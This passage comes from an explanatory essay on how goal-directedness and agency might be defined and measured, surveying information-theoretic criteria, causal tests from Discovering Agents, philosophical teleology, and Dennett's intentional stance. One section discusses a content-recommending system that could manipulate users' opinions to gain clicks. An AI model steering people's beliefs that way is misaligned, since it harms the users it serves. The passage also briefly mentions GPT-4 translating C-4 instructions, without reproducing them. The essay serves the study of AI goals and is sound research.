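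One reply is that the thermostat is not faulty and its dial is misprinted. On this view, a goal is whatever the variable brings about, so the position marked 18 is the position for 21. This is reasonable when the labels have no prior meaning. Eysenbach and colleagues, for example, could swap their simulated robot's labels for running forwards and doing flips without making any difference. *Goal Revelation* therefore treats relabelling as harmless when the variable belongs to the system itself, but as a failure when it stands for what someone else wants.

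If the goal is whatever the variable usually brings about, a system can miss its goal occasionally, as the archer does when the wind catches an arrow, but it can't consistently miss in the same way. If the wind carried 60% of the arrows she aimed at the left target into the right one, we would have to say that she was trying to hit the right target, even though she was aiming at the left.

The opposite reply is that some further condition must fix what each value of the variable stands for. You could write this as a rule c that assigns an outcome to each value of G, so that the system succeeds when S = c(G). For the thermostat, the rule could come from the numbers on the dial, in which case the miswired thermostat has the goal of 18 degrees and fails to reach it every time. For the dog that van Dijk and colleagues mention, whose master gives it a command, the rule could come from what the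 master means by the words. For an organism's own goals, it might come from the history of selection that produced the variable.

This reply allows for consistent error, but the rule has to come from somewhere, and behaviour can't supply it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The observed policy is p(R). Now define a contrary planner, −p, that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

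(−p)(−R) = p(R).

Someone who wants a warm room and acts sensibly behaves exactly like someone who wants a cold room and always acts against that wish. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, because both descriptions predict the same behaviour in all of them. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't help either, because the descriptions differ only by two minus signs, one on the goal and one on how the person pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that choosing between them requires "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and how rational they are. People routinely judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree, so they must already share such assumptions.

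Unlike in this case, you can open the thermostat and look at the dial, but the dial's position doesn't tell you which temperature it represents. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* similarly argues that attempts to find goals inside AI models depend on what the internal states mean.

The measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* gives a mouse that always runs away from cheese the same score for wanting cheese as a mouse that always runs towards it. The paper defends this on the ground that neither result is likely to be an accident, but also suggests making the score negative if the system does worse than it would by acting at random. This adjustment works only if you already know which utility function to test. If you search through all the utility functions that depend on whether the mouse gets the cheese, you will find one that rewards avoiding it, and the fleeing mouse will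 get a high positive score for that one. The search therefore again treats whatever the system brings about as its goal.

Requiring a system to do better than chance also risks confusing having a goal with being good at achieving it. A post on LessWrong gives two examples. A chess player who faces much stronger opponents loses most games, so a simple comparison of explanations might favour the view that the player is trying to lose. By the same reasoning, a wasp that flies into a trap baited with sugar water seems to want to be trapped. Comparison with random behaviour probably avoids this mistake for the chess player, who would do even worse by moving pieces at random. It doesn't avoid the mistake for the wasp, which would be less likely to enter the trap if it flew at random.

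The post's solution is to include the wasp's mistaken beliefs in the explanation. The wasp wants to take food back to the nest and overestimates its chances of getting out. This is surely closer to the truth, but an explanation that allows for any error in reasoning can fit any behaviour to any goal. The post gives the example of a "perfect contrarian" planner, whose actions depend on its goal as completely as a sensible planner's do.

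### Swapped controls

A person who confuses the hot and cold taps also gets the opposite of what she wants, but unlike the miswired thermostat, she soon notices and uses the other tap. We can test whether the criterion detects this kind of difference with a machine that steers a boat to the left or right bank by pressing one of two buttons. On a random half of the trips, someone has swapped the wires so that the left button takes the boat to the right bank. E records whether the controls are normal or swapped, and a separate coin toss sets the goal G.

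The first machine detects E and corrects for it. When the controls are normal it presses the button that matches its goal, and when they are swapped it presses the other one. The boat always reaches the correct bank, so S = G and I(G;S) = 1 bit. The left button is equally likely under either goal, so I(A;G) = 0. If you know the button, the bank still tells you the goal, so I(G;S|A) = 1 bit. The full formula gives

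I(A;G|S) = 0 − 1 + 1 = 0.

The second machine is a reflex and always presses the button that matches its goal, so A = G and I(A;G) = 1 bit. Since half of the trips have swapped controls, the boat is equally likely to reach either bank whatever the goal, and I(G;S) = 0. Once you know the button, the goal has nothing left to reveal, so I(G;S|A) = 0. Therefore

I(A;G|S) = 1 − 0 + 0 = 1 bit.

The reflex fails both parts of the criterion. The table shows how this depends on how often the controls are swapped, again in bits.

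| Controls | Machine | I(A;G) | I(G;S) | I(A;G\|S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always normal | Corrects for E | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always normal | Reflex | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Swapped one time in ten | Corrects for E | 0.531 | 1 | 0 |
| Swapped one time in ten | Reflex | 1 | 0.531 | 0.469 |
| Swapped half the time | Corrects for E | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Swapped half the time | Reflex | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always swapped | Corrects for E | 1 | 1 | 0 |
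| Always swapped | Reflex | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the controls are always normal, the two machines press the same buttons and the criterion can't distinguish them. The circumstances therefore have to vary. The results from different circumstances also have to be pooled, because if you calculate I(A;G|S) separately for the normal trips and the swapped trips, the reflex gets zero both times.

When the controls are always swapped, the reflex behaves like the miswired thermostat. If a goal is whatever the variable brings about, the same machine with the same setting pursues the left bank or the right bank depending on how it is wired. The correcting machine's setting leads to the same bank either way, which is a better reason for saying that the setting stands for that bank. But varying the circumstances doesn't show whether the setting names the bank to reach or the bank to avoid. A machine that detected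 E and always took the boat to the bank opposite the one named on its switch would also pass in every row. This machine is another example of Armstrong and Mindermann's contrary planner.

The reflex gets the same score when its controls are swapped one time in ten as the archer does in the wind. The two cases have exactly the same probabilities for G, A and S, so nothing calculated from those three variables can separate them. We excuse the archer because she can't foresee the gusts, but we fault the reflex because a better machine would have checked the wires. The repair for noise makes this problem worse by letting the reflex pass, because each button has its own outcome distribution when you average over the state of the wires. If you instead calculate Q separately for normal and swapped wires, the reflex fails by 0.469 bits, as before. To choose between the two calculations, you have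 to say whether the machine should have taken the state of the wires into account.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, make a similar allowance when they use mechanised causal graphs to test whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. One of their examples is a mouse that looks for cheese on ice, where it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. When they consider changes to the ice or the position of the cheese, they assume that the mouse can learn of them, for instance over repeated trials. They also mention a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. It reduces the flow as well as anything made for the purpose, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

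Psychologists who study animal learning have used a related test for decades. *Hierarchical Action Control* describes an action as goal-directed if it is sensitive to changes in both its causal relationship to its consequences and the value of those consequences. If a rat's lever-pressing for food is goal-directed, the rat should press less when pressing no longer produces food, and also when it no longer wants the food. These two changes correspond to changing E and G in the boat example. An action that fails the test may be a habit.

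*Goals and Habits in the Brain* explains why researchers moved this work away from mazes. An animal that finds its way to food might be using a special mechanism for geometry, or it might be approaching things it associates with food, whether or not approaching them helps. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, showed how misleading approach can be by testing forty hungry chicks one at a time in a straight runway, with a familiar food cup that moved whenever the chick did. For twenty chicks, the cup moved half as far as the chick in the same direction, so a chick that ran a metre towards it got half a metre closer. For the other twenty, the cup moved twice as far as the chick in the same direction, so a chick that ran a metre towards it ended up a metre further away, and could reach the food only by walking away and letting the cup catch up.

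The first group of chicks performed well and the second did not. *Motivational Mechanisms and Outcome Expectancies Underlying the Approach Bias toward Addictive Substances* attributes the second group's difficulty to a Pavlovian bias, a tendency that comes from the association between a signal and food rather than from what the response achieves. In an ordinary farmyard, where food stays in place, a chick running to its food would look goal-directed.

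It would be harsh to conclude that chicks don't pursue food, since food never moves away at twice their speed in the conditions they are adapted to, and people have trouble with reversed controls too. Any real system will fail in some circumstances, as the wasp does among traps but not among flowers, so the result depends on which circumstances the tester includes.

How often each circumstance occurs matters less. As long as the controls are sometimes normal and sometimes swapped, the correcting machine scores zero and the reflex doesn't. But the reflex's exact score depends on how often the experimenter swaps the controls. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* acknowledges a related weakness in its own measure, which depends on the situations a system actually encounters. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice takes them into different parts of the world.

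Testing a system in a wider range of circumstances also doesn't rule out a more elaborate reflex. The correcting machine needs only a list of four entries, one for each combination of goal and wiring. Under a third wiring that wasn't on the list, the machine would fail as the simple reflex did. The test therefore shows how many kinds of change a system can cope with, but someone still has to decide how many are enough to count as pursuing a goal.

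The answer can also depend on where you draw the boundary of the system. The working thermostat copes with changes in the weather, but it would behave the same way if someone replaced its heater with a cooler. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't count an existing thermostat as an agent. Its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues do count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent.

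## Acting because of consequences: causal definitions

When Kenton and colleagues refuse to count an existing thermostat as an agent, they are applying a recent version of an old idea, which is that a system has a goal if it acts as it does because of what its actions lead to. The philosophers Charles Taylor (in 1964) and Larry Wright (in 1976) gave this idea its best-known form. As Trusted's *Teleological Explanations* (1987) sets out Wright's version, a creature does B for the sake of G if two things are true:

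- B tends to bring about G.
- B occurs because it has that tendency.

A stone rolling down a hill tends to end up at the bottom, but it doesn't roll because rolling leads there. It would start rolling just the same if a ledge were going to stop it halfway.

Bennett, in *Cognitive ethology*, uses Taylor's idea to describe what an observer should look for. G is an animal's goal if the animal reliably does whatever would soon get it G, provided it is able to. For example, an animal whose goal is eating will kill when killing would lead to eating, and climb when climbing would lead to eating.

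In Wright's formula, the cause is B's tendency to lead to G, which exists before B occurs. G itself, which may never happen, isn't the cause, although the word "because" can make it look as if the future causes the present. The philosopher Ruth Millikan objected that a present tendency can't explain something else in the present, so the formula should refer to the results of B on past occasions. Koons, in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation* (1998), replies that the tendency is a general fact about how the world works, and that such facts can be part of a causal explanation. For example, the fact that wings enable flight helped the ancestors of today's birds to survive, so it helps to explain why today's birds have wings. Koons calls this higher-order causation because one causal connection is among the causes of something else.

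Koons also gives a test for whether a causal connection plays this part. In a situation that was enough to produce B, the fact that B leads to G was indispensable if no part of the situation that leaves out this fact would have been enough to produce B.

### Ice, silt and welfare

Koons uses two examples to show that Wright's formula is too broad. Ice in a rock crevice keeps the crevice open, and it is there because it keeps the crevice open. Fast water in a channel stops silt from settling, and it flows fast because it stops the silt from settling. Both examples resemble the marble in the bowl, and the problem they raise is general. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, contrasts a woodpecker hunting for grubs with a pendulum returning to rest, and looks to value to explain the difference.

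Woodfield (1976) had already taken this position in *Teleology*. As Koons reports the argument, Wright's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and the effect must also contribute to the organism's well-being. This excludes ice, which has no well-being. Koons adds an example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, in which a regime kills the members of a minority who lack a gene that makes seeing painful and nearly impossible. The gene then spreads because it damages vision, as Wright's formula requires, but it would be odd to say that the gene is for damaging vision.

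*Woodfield's Analysis of Teleology* (2022) objects that Woodfield's account uses "good" in two senses: "desired" for purposes and the functions of artefacts, and "beneficial" for biological functions. Neither sense works very well for defining goals. A smoker who goes out for cigarettes has a goal that isn't beneficial, and if we define a goal as something desired, we still have to say what it means for a system to desire something.

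Koons worries instead that an extra clause about welfare might only create a second sense of the word "function". His revision tries to make welfare part of the explanation. A trait has a proper function if it exists because of what it does, this function fits into a mostly harmonious system with the thing's other functions, and that harmony helps explain why things of this kind exist. The gene does not qualify because its effect conflicts with nearly everything else the body does, and the ice does not qualify because it has no system of functions for its effect to fit into.

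Koons also wants to allow that things with unusual histories can have functions. If a bird formed by chance in a swamp, with no ancestors, its wings would still be for flying, because things organised that way almost always arise through natural selection. A stone shaped by chance like a crude arrowhead does not have an arrowhead's function, because accidents produce such stones fairly often.

This seems a reasonable account of what organs are for, but it is less helpful with the goals of particular actions. It is also unclear what it implies for the target-seeking torpedo that Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted to include, since the torpedo destroys itself in performing its main function.

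### Systems that would adapt

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. This definition doesn't refer to value, and it allows an experiment to test whether a system acts because of the consequences. For example, a firm that sets a price to maximise its profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers reacted differently to prices.

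To describe the experiment, they pair every variable in a causal graph with a mechanism variable, written with a tilde. In their example of a mouse on ice, D is the direction the mouse chooses, X is the square where it ends up, and U is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. D̃ is the mouse's policy, X̃ is how slippery the ice is, and Ũ is how likely the cheese is to be on each side. The graph that contains both kinds of variable is called a mechanised causal graph.

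Researchers who work with causal models usually assume that mechanisms don't affect each other. For example, the law that relates air temperature to altitude stays the same when a country's altitude changes. Kenton and colleagues allow arrows between mechanisms and use these arrows to look for agents. An arrow from Ũ to D̃ means that the mouse's policy would change if the cheese tended to be somewhere else.

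This arrow arises because a change to a mechanism lasts for many trials, and the policy is whatever the mouse settles into after it has had time to learn. The arrow seems to run backwards in time, since the mouse chooses before it finds the cheese, and Kenton and colleagues note that it closely matches Garrabrant's remark that agency is time travel. They show how the arrow arises with a program that repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain payoffs. Its rule for the second round depends on what it received in the first. If you draw a single round to stand for all of them, this dependence becomes an arrow from the payoff mechanism to the rule.

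You find the arrows by experiment. To see whether W affects V, you fix every other variable, set W to two different values and check whether V's probability distribution changes. You repeat this for every setting of the other variables, and you test mechanisms in the same way as ordinary variables.

An arrow into the policy doesn't yet show what the mouse wants, because its policy also depends on the ice, which matters to it only as a way of getting to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues therefore pick out some of the arrows between mechanisms as "terminal". An arrow from W̃ to Ṽ is terminal if

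1. Ṽ still responds to W̃ when you have stopped everything downstream from responding to W, and
2. Ṽ no longer responds to W̃ when you have stopped everything downstream from responding to V.

The first condition requires W to matter for its own sake, and the second requires V to adapt because of its effects. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and a utility if one leads out of it. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent, and any remaining variables are chance events.

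### The mouse, step by step

In the paper's example, the mouse starts in the middle of three squares. It slips the wrong way 25% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

The table gives the chances for this case and for some changes to the two mechanisms.

| Slips | Cheese on the right | Chance if it tries right | Chance if it tries left | Best choice |
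|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90% | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 25% | 10% | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 75% | 90% | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 40% | 90% | 58% | 42% | Right |
| 25% | 50% | 50% | 50% | Either |

If an experimenter moves the cheese from mostly right to mostly left and lets the mouse find out, the mouse's policy will change because the best choice has changed. This gives an arrow from Ũ to D̃. Making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way also changes its policy, which gives an arrow from X̃ to D̃. Raising the chance of slipping from 25% to only 40% would not reveal this dependence, and neither would any change to the ice if the cheese were equally likely to be on either side, so the procedure has to try many settings. D̃ has no arrows to the other mechanisms because training the mouse to go left doesn't affect the ice or the cheese.

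The arrow from Ũ to D̃ automatically meets the first condition for being terminal, because nothing in the graph is downstream of U. To test the second, the experimenter cuts the link between the mouse's choice and its position, for instance by carrying the mouse to the left square on every trial. The direction the mouse sets off in then makes no difference, so its policy will stay the same wherever the cheese is, assuming it doesn't change its behaviour for no reason. The arrow therefore meets the second condition too, and is terminal.

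The arrow from X̃ to D̃ fails. If the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to care about the ice, so its policy stops responding to it. The mouse goes to a square only to get the cheese, so X is a chance variable, while D is a decision and U is a utility.

Kenton and colleagues don't discuss the ice in the crevice, but their second condition seems to exclude it without mentioning welfare. If each winter is treated as a trial, the amount of ice does respond to the effect of ice, because if ice stopped holding the crevice open, the crevice would close up and later winters would bring less ice. But the ice also responds to the state of the crevice when it can't affect that state. If the crevice is wedged open with steel, ice forms every winter, and if it is filled with cement, none does. An agent that wanted only an open crevice would have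 no reason to behave differently in these two cases.

A thermostat fails the condition in the same way. It runs the heater all night in a room that stays at 15 degrees whatever the heater does, and never turns it on in a room that stays at 25. The condition is rather strict, since people who keep trying to start a broken boiler in a cold house would fail it too.

### What the theorems guarantee

The paper's main theorem concerns a system that really does consist of agents with decisions and utilities. Under five assumptions, the procedure recovers the correct graph, including which decisions and utilities belong to which agent. The assumptions are roughly these:

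- Every connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent, and contains at least one of each.
- Agents maximise expected utility in every situation, after any change to the mechanisms.
- An agent with several equally good policies always picks the same one.
- Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows leading into them.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way.

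Two further theorems show that graphs of decisions and utilities and mechanised causal graphs can be translated into each other. Converting a graph of decisions and utilities into a mechanised causal graph and back loses nothing. The same is true when starting from a mechanised causal graph, provided that every mechanism that responds to another one belongs to a decision.

The main theorem therefore guarantees that the procedure will find any ideal agents that are present, but not that everything the procedure labels as an agent is one. Kenton and colleagues say that the procedure will still find decisions under weaker conditions, but may then produce false positives. Assuming that only decisions have terminal arrows leading into them also comes close to assuming the definition.

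They give two examples in which the first assumption fails. In the first, a robot helps a person and shares the person's utility, and the procedure merges the two into one agent. In the second, one agent's choice affects another agent's utility but doesn't directly affect its own, which depends on the second agent's choice. The first agent can still influence its own utility through its policy, because the second agent responds to that policy, but the procedure labels the first agent's decision and utility as chance events.

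The method can also reveal influence that a simpler diagram hides. In one of the paper's examples, a system recommends content online. To stop it from manipulating people's opinions to get more clicks, its designers reward it for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. A graph of decisions and utilities seems to show that the system has no reason to change anyone's mind. But if the designers built the model from records of past clicks, a difference in how people's opinions respond to what they see would change the records, and therefore the predictions and the system's policy. The mechanised graph shows this dependence as a path, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that the system can be seen as influencing people in a goal-directed way.

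### An arrow and an independence

The screening-off criterion and the causal test vary different things. To apply the criterion, you change the goal and look for an independence among the ordinary variables: I(A;G|S) = 0, with I(G;S) > 0. To apply the causal test, you leave the goal alone, change how actions lead to outcomes, and look for an arrow from the mechanism of the outcome to the policy. If S̃ is the mechanism of the future state, there is such an arrow if

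P(A | G = g, do(S̃ = m)) ≠ P(A | G = g, do(S̃ = m′))

for some goal g and some pair of mechanisms m and m′, with everything else held fixed.

The causal test has the advantage of not needing a variable for the goal. The mouse always wants cheese, so G is constant and the criterion's second part, I(G;S) > 0, can't hold. To use the criterion, you would have to find something inside the mouse that could be set to make it want something else.

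Neither test implies the other. The delivery robot that runs on a plain list of routes meets the criterion, but there is no arrow, because the list would stay the same if roadworks diverted the library road to the station. A second robot might use a map to plan new routes when the roads change, but also obey a switch that selects scenic paths or fast roads. It has the arrow but fails the criterion, because the position of the switch can't be inferred from the robot's destination. The archer in the wind also fails the criterion, though she would change her aim if she learned that the wind now carried most of her shots to the other target.

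The two definitions agree when control is perfect and the means have to change. If a system always brings about the state its goal specifies, regardless of how actions lead to outcomes, the goal can be inferred from the future state, so I(A;G|S) = 0 and I(G;S) > 0. If the same goal sometimes requires different actions, the system's actions must also depend on how the world works, which gives the arrow that the causal definition requires. The machine that corrected for swapped controls is an example.

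### Objections to the causal test

Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, whether a system is an agent depends on whether you count the process that created it as part of the system. They apply their treatment of the thermostat to programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Most such programs have a fixed policy once training ends and wouldn't adapt if their actions had different effects, so the trained program is generally not an agent, while the training process is. In a comment on their online post about the paper, a commenter objects that most people think of an agent as a physical thing, and that it is strange to call a thing together with its process of creation an agent.

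Kenton and colleagues admit that this may seem inconvenient, but regard it as an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them. That is plausible for a thermostat, whose purpose we would attribute to its designers. It is more awkward for a trained program that keeps steering towards something long after its training has finished, because predicting what the program will do next is a question about the program, while the definition attributes the goal to the training process.

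What counts as a decision or a utility also depends on which variables the graph includes. In one of the paper's examples, a blueprint determines how someone builds a thermometer, and the thermometer determines whether the reading is correct. When the graph includes all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the utility. Leaving out only the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out only the reading makes it the utility. Kenton and colleagues accept this, and hold that it makes sense to call something a decision or a utility only relative to a choice of variables. The three graphs are consistent, since someone chose a blueprint, thereby chose what thermometer to produce, and wanted it to read correctly.

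A poor choice of variables can still mislead. In a common design for learning programs, a "critic" predicts the reward for each action and an "actor" uses those predictions to choose what to do. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that a diagram with the critic as the only agent wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence the world or its reward. The causal test finds two agents. If actions start to affect the world differently, the critic's predictions change, but the actor responds only to those predictions. If the critic is left out of the graph, the test finds one agent that seeks reward.

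Another difficulty is that the test requires intervening on mechanisms. The commenter on the post argues that if nobody can alter a mechanism, or observe it except through the variable it governs, it is only a product of the modeller's imagination. Kenton and colleagues themselves advise using a variable only if it is clear how to measure and set it, and they apply this to mechanisms too. Mechanisms are easy to measure and set in a computer simulation, but nobody knows how to temporarily give a person different preferences. Kenton and colleagues also recommend the procedure for thought experiments, but the result of a thought experiment depends on what you already believe about the system.

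The same comment casts doubt on the line between mechanisms and ordinary variables. In the repeated trials that Kenton and colleagues describe, the mouse can adapt only between trials, so a change within a single trial doesn't affect its policy, whereas a person can revise a whole plan after one piece of news. Where the line is drawn can also determine whether a thermostat's policy adapts to the weather. If the graph contains only heating time and room temperature, the weather is part of the mechanism that connects them, and the thermostat's heating times respond to it. If the weather is a variable in the graph, the thermostat has one fixed rule for all weathers, so its policy doesn't change.

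### Intended effects and side effects

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) distinguish the effects that an agent intends from those it merely foresees. On their definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent if that action were also guaranteed to cause the outcome. In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but still would if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

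The formal condition compares the policy π that the agent follows with an alternative policy π′. Let Y be a set of outcomes. The agent intends the outcomes in Y if, for some alternative π′,

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y fixed at the values it would have under π],

and no smaller set would do. Suppose the payout is worth 10 to Bob and losing the garage costs him 3. The fire is worth 7, and doing nothing is worth 0. With the payout guaranteed, doing nothing is worth 10, which is more than 7, so he intends the payout. With only the destruction of the car guaranteed, doing nothing is still worth 0, so he doesn't intend that. Fixing both also gives 10, but the payout is enough by itself, and the requirement that no smaller set would do keeps the car out.

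The definition uses sets because people often act for several reasons. In another of the paper's examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and she wouldn't give for any one of these alone. If each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 5, giving is worth 7. If she were guaranteed one benefit whether or not she gave, not giving would be worth only 4, so she would still give. Guaranteeing any two would make not giving worth 8, so she would stop. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so she intends all three. She also gets signed up for the charity's newsletter, which she doesn't intend.

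Ward and colleagues refine the condition further by fixing an outcome only in certain circumstances. An app might show addictive content to keep someone watching. If the viewer falls asleep with the app running, the app didn't intend the watch time that follows, because that would have happened whatever the app showed.

Means count as intended too. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, since it could skip that step if the beans were going to arrive anyway. Intent also depends on what the agent believes. Louis, on his way to kill his uncle, loses control of his car from nerves and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle, so he didn't intend the death he caused.

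The screening-off criterion can wrongly count Bob as pursuing the destruction of the car. Let G be whether he needs money, decided by a coin toss, A whether he starts a fire, and S the state of the car. Suppose he starts a fire exactly when he needs money, and the fire always destroys the car. G and A can then both be inferred from S, so I(A;G|S) = 0 and I(G;S) = 1 bit, which satisfies the criterion.

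Varying the circumstances can help the criterion separate what Bob wants from what he doesn't care about. If the car is somewhere else on a random half of the nights and Bob starts his fire regardless, an undamaged car no longer shows whether there was a fire, and I(A;G|S) rises to about 0.69 bits for the car. If Bob instead hears beforehand on half of the nights that the insurer won't pay, and leaves the garage alone on those nights, the payout still occurs exactly when there is a fire, so I(A;G|S) stays at zero for the payout. But if the insurer refuses half of the claims without warning, I(A;G|S) is about 0.69 bits for the payout too, and the criterion no longer separates the two. Ward and colleagues' condition still does, because it compares what Bob's options are worth to him.

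That comparison requires knowing Bob's utilities and beliefs. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which an observer fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent does as well as possible after every intervention and changes its policy only when the change benefits it. They also cite a result that such agents must encode a correct causal model of their surroundings.

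Ward and colleagues first apply the behavioural version to earlier experiments with programs trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One program was trained with the coin always at the far end of the level. When researchers later put the coin directly in front of this program, it ignored the coin and ran to the end. They conclude that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. A program trained with coins in many places did change course, so by their test it intended to get the coin. They acknowledge that the definition requires checking every possible set of outcomes, which isn't feasible.

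Their other tests used GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew an aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call an ambulance and not to try treating themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

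In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It gave hints until the user mentioned a banana, but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple instead. When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the user to "monkey" first. A change in the prompt changed the behaviour of a network with fixed weights, so a trained program can adapt to some changes without further training.

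These are single conversations, and slight changes of wording can alter a language model's reply, so it is risky to assume, as Ward and colleagues do, that the policy has changed whenever the meaning of the reply has. In one of their examples, GPT-4 translated a French text containing instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make C-4.

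Ward and colleagues offer two interpretations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, much as Louis didn't recognise his uncle, and in that case it didn't intend the result. Or the mention of C-4 may have changed how GPT-4 balanced being helpful against avoiding harm, in which case the original translation may have been intentional. The added sentence was meant to fix one outcome and change nothing else, but it also gave GPT-4 new information, so we can't tell from the changed reply which interpretation is right.

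## Goal-directedness as predictive usefulness

Ward and colleagues' test for intention starts from what an agent wants and believes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett started instead from prediction, arguing that a system has wants and beliefs if ascribing them to it is a reliable way to predict what it will do.

Dennett's essay *True Believers* (1981) describes this "intentional stance" as a procedure. You treat an object as a rational agent, and work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want. You then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett contrasts this with two other ways to predict behaviour. In the physical stance, you use the laws of physics and the object's physical make-up. In the design stance, you assume that the object will do what it was designed to do, as when you expect an alarm clock to ring at the time you set.

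You can take the intentional stance towards anything. Dennett's example is a lectern, which we could say believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we could already predict that without the stance. The stance is more useful for predicting people. Dennett imagines a woman on the phone to her husband, who is bringing his boss home for dinner, asking him to buy wine on the way. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A Martian who knew all of physics but had no notion of belief or desire would have to calculate the paths of an enormous number of particles to predict the same thing.

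Dennett thinks the Martian would be missing something real. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he counts a pattern in data as real if the data can be described more compactly than by listing every item, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. The description may get some items wrong if it is sufficiently shorter than the list. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, take the intentional stance to imply that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is an agent, but *Real Patterns* is more moderate.

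Dennett's account doesn't require an internal goal variable. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity. You can use a chair's centre of gravity to predict whether it will tip over, but you won't find it by taking the chair apart. Similarly, "he wants to be home by seven" describes a pattern in everything a person does, and nothing in his head has to correspond to it.

Defining goal-directedness by predictive usefulness also makes simple devices worth studying. Even if thermostats lack something that real agents have, a theory of the sense in which a thermostat behaves as though it were an agent is useful. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) calls this "as-if" agency.

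To turn the intentional stance into a measure, you have to specify two things that Dennett leaves open. The first is how competently the system pursues its goal, because a goal alone doesn't predict behaviour. The second is what to compare the stance's predictions with, because a prediction is useful only relative to another. The measures below differ mainly in this second choice.

### Agents and devices

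*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the intentional stance with the physical stance. It treats a system as receiving a sequence of inputs x and producing a sequence of outputs y. A "device" is a rule that gives the probability of each output directly from what came before. An "agent" is a utility function together with the assumption that the system usually picks an output that is best according to that function.

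An observer doesn't know which device or which agent the system might be, so Orseau and colleagues average over all of them, using weights w that say how plausible each one is beforehand:

M_dev(y|x) = Σ w_d P(y | x, device d),

M_agt(y|x) = Σ w_u P(y | x, agent with utility function u).

If agents and devices are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | x, y) = M_agt(y|x) / [M_agt(y|x) + M_dev(y|x)].

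A falling stone should be classified as a device, because Newton's laws explain why it follows a parabola and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is colder than the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, maps a board position directly to a move, and it plays well even without the search through future moves that normally accompanies it. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

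Orseau and colleagues tested the formula on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each agent they considered has the goal of reaching one of the balloons. It takes a best step with probability 1 − ε and some other step with probability ε, and the calculation averages over all values of ε because the observer doesn't know ε. The devices can detect only what is in the next cell and which way they last moved. That makes 24 possible situations with four moves in each, or about 10¹⁴ different devices, not counting the random errors that devices may also make.

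For each explanation, the table gives minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the triangle's moves. A lower number means a better prediction, and a difference of 1 means the better explanation gave the moves about 2.7 times the probability.

| What the triangle did | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
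| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for the magenta balloon, then turned and went to the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct route to the magenta balloon favours the agent explanation over the device explanation by about 940 to 1. The roundabout route to the blue balloon favours it by almost 100,000 to 1, although the triangle took nearly twice as many steps as it needed. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, so reaching it at all is strong evidence for the agent explanation. In another trial, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall. The evidence clearly favoured the device explanation, because a single reflex accounts for everything the triangle did, even though its behaviour could look like a goal of avoiding walls.

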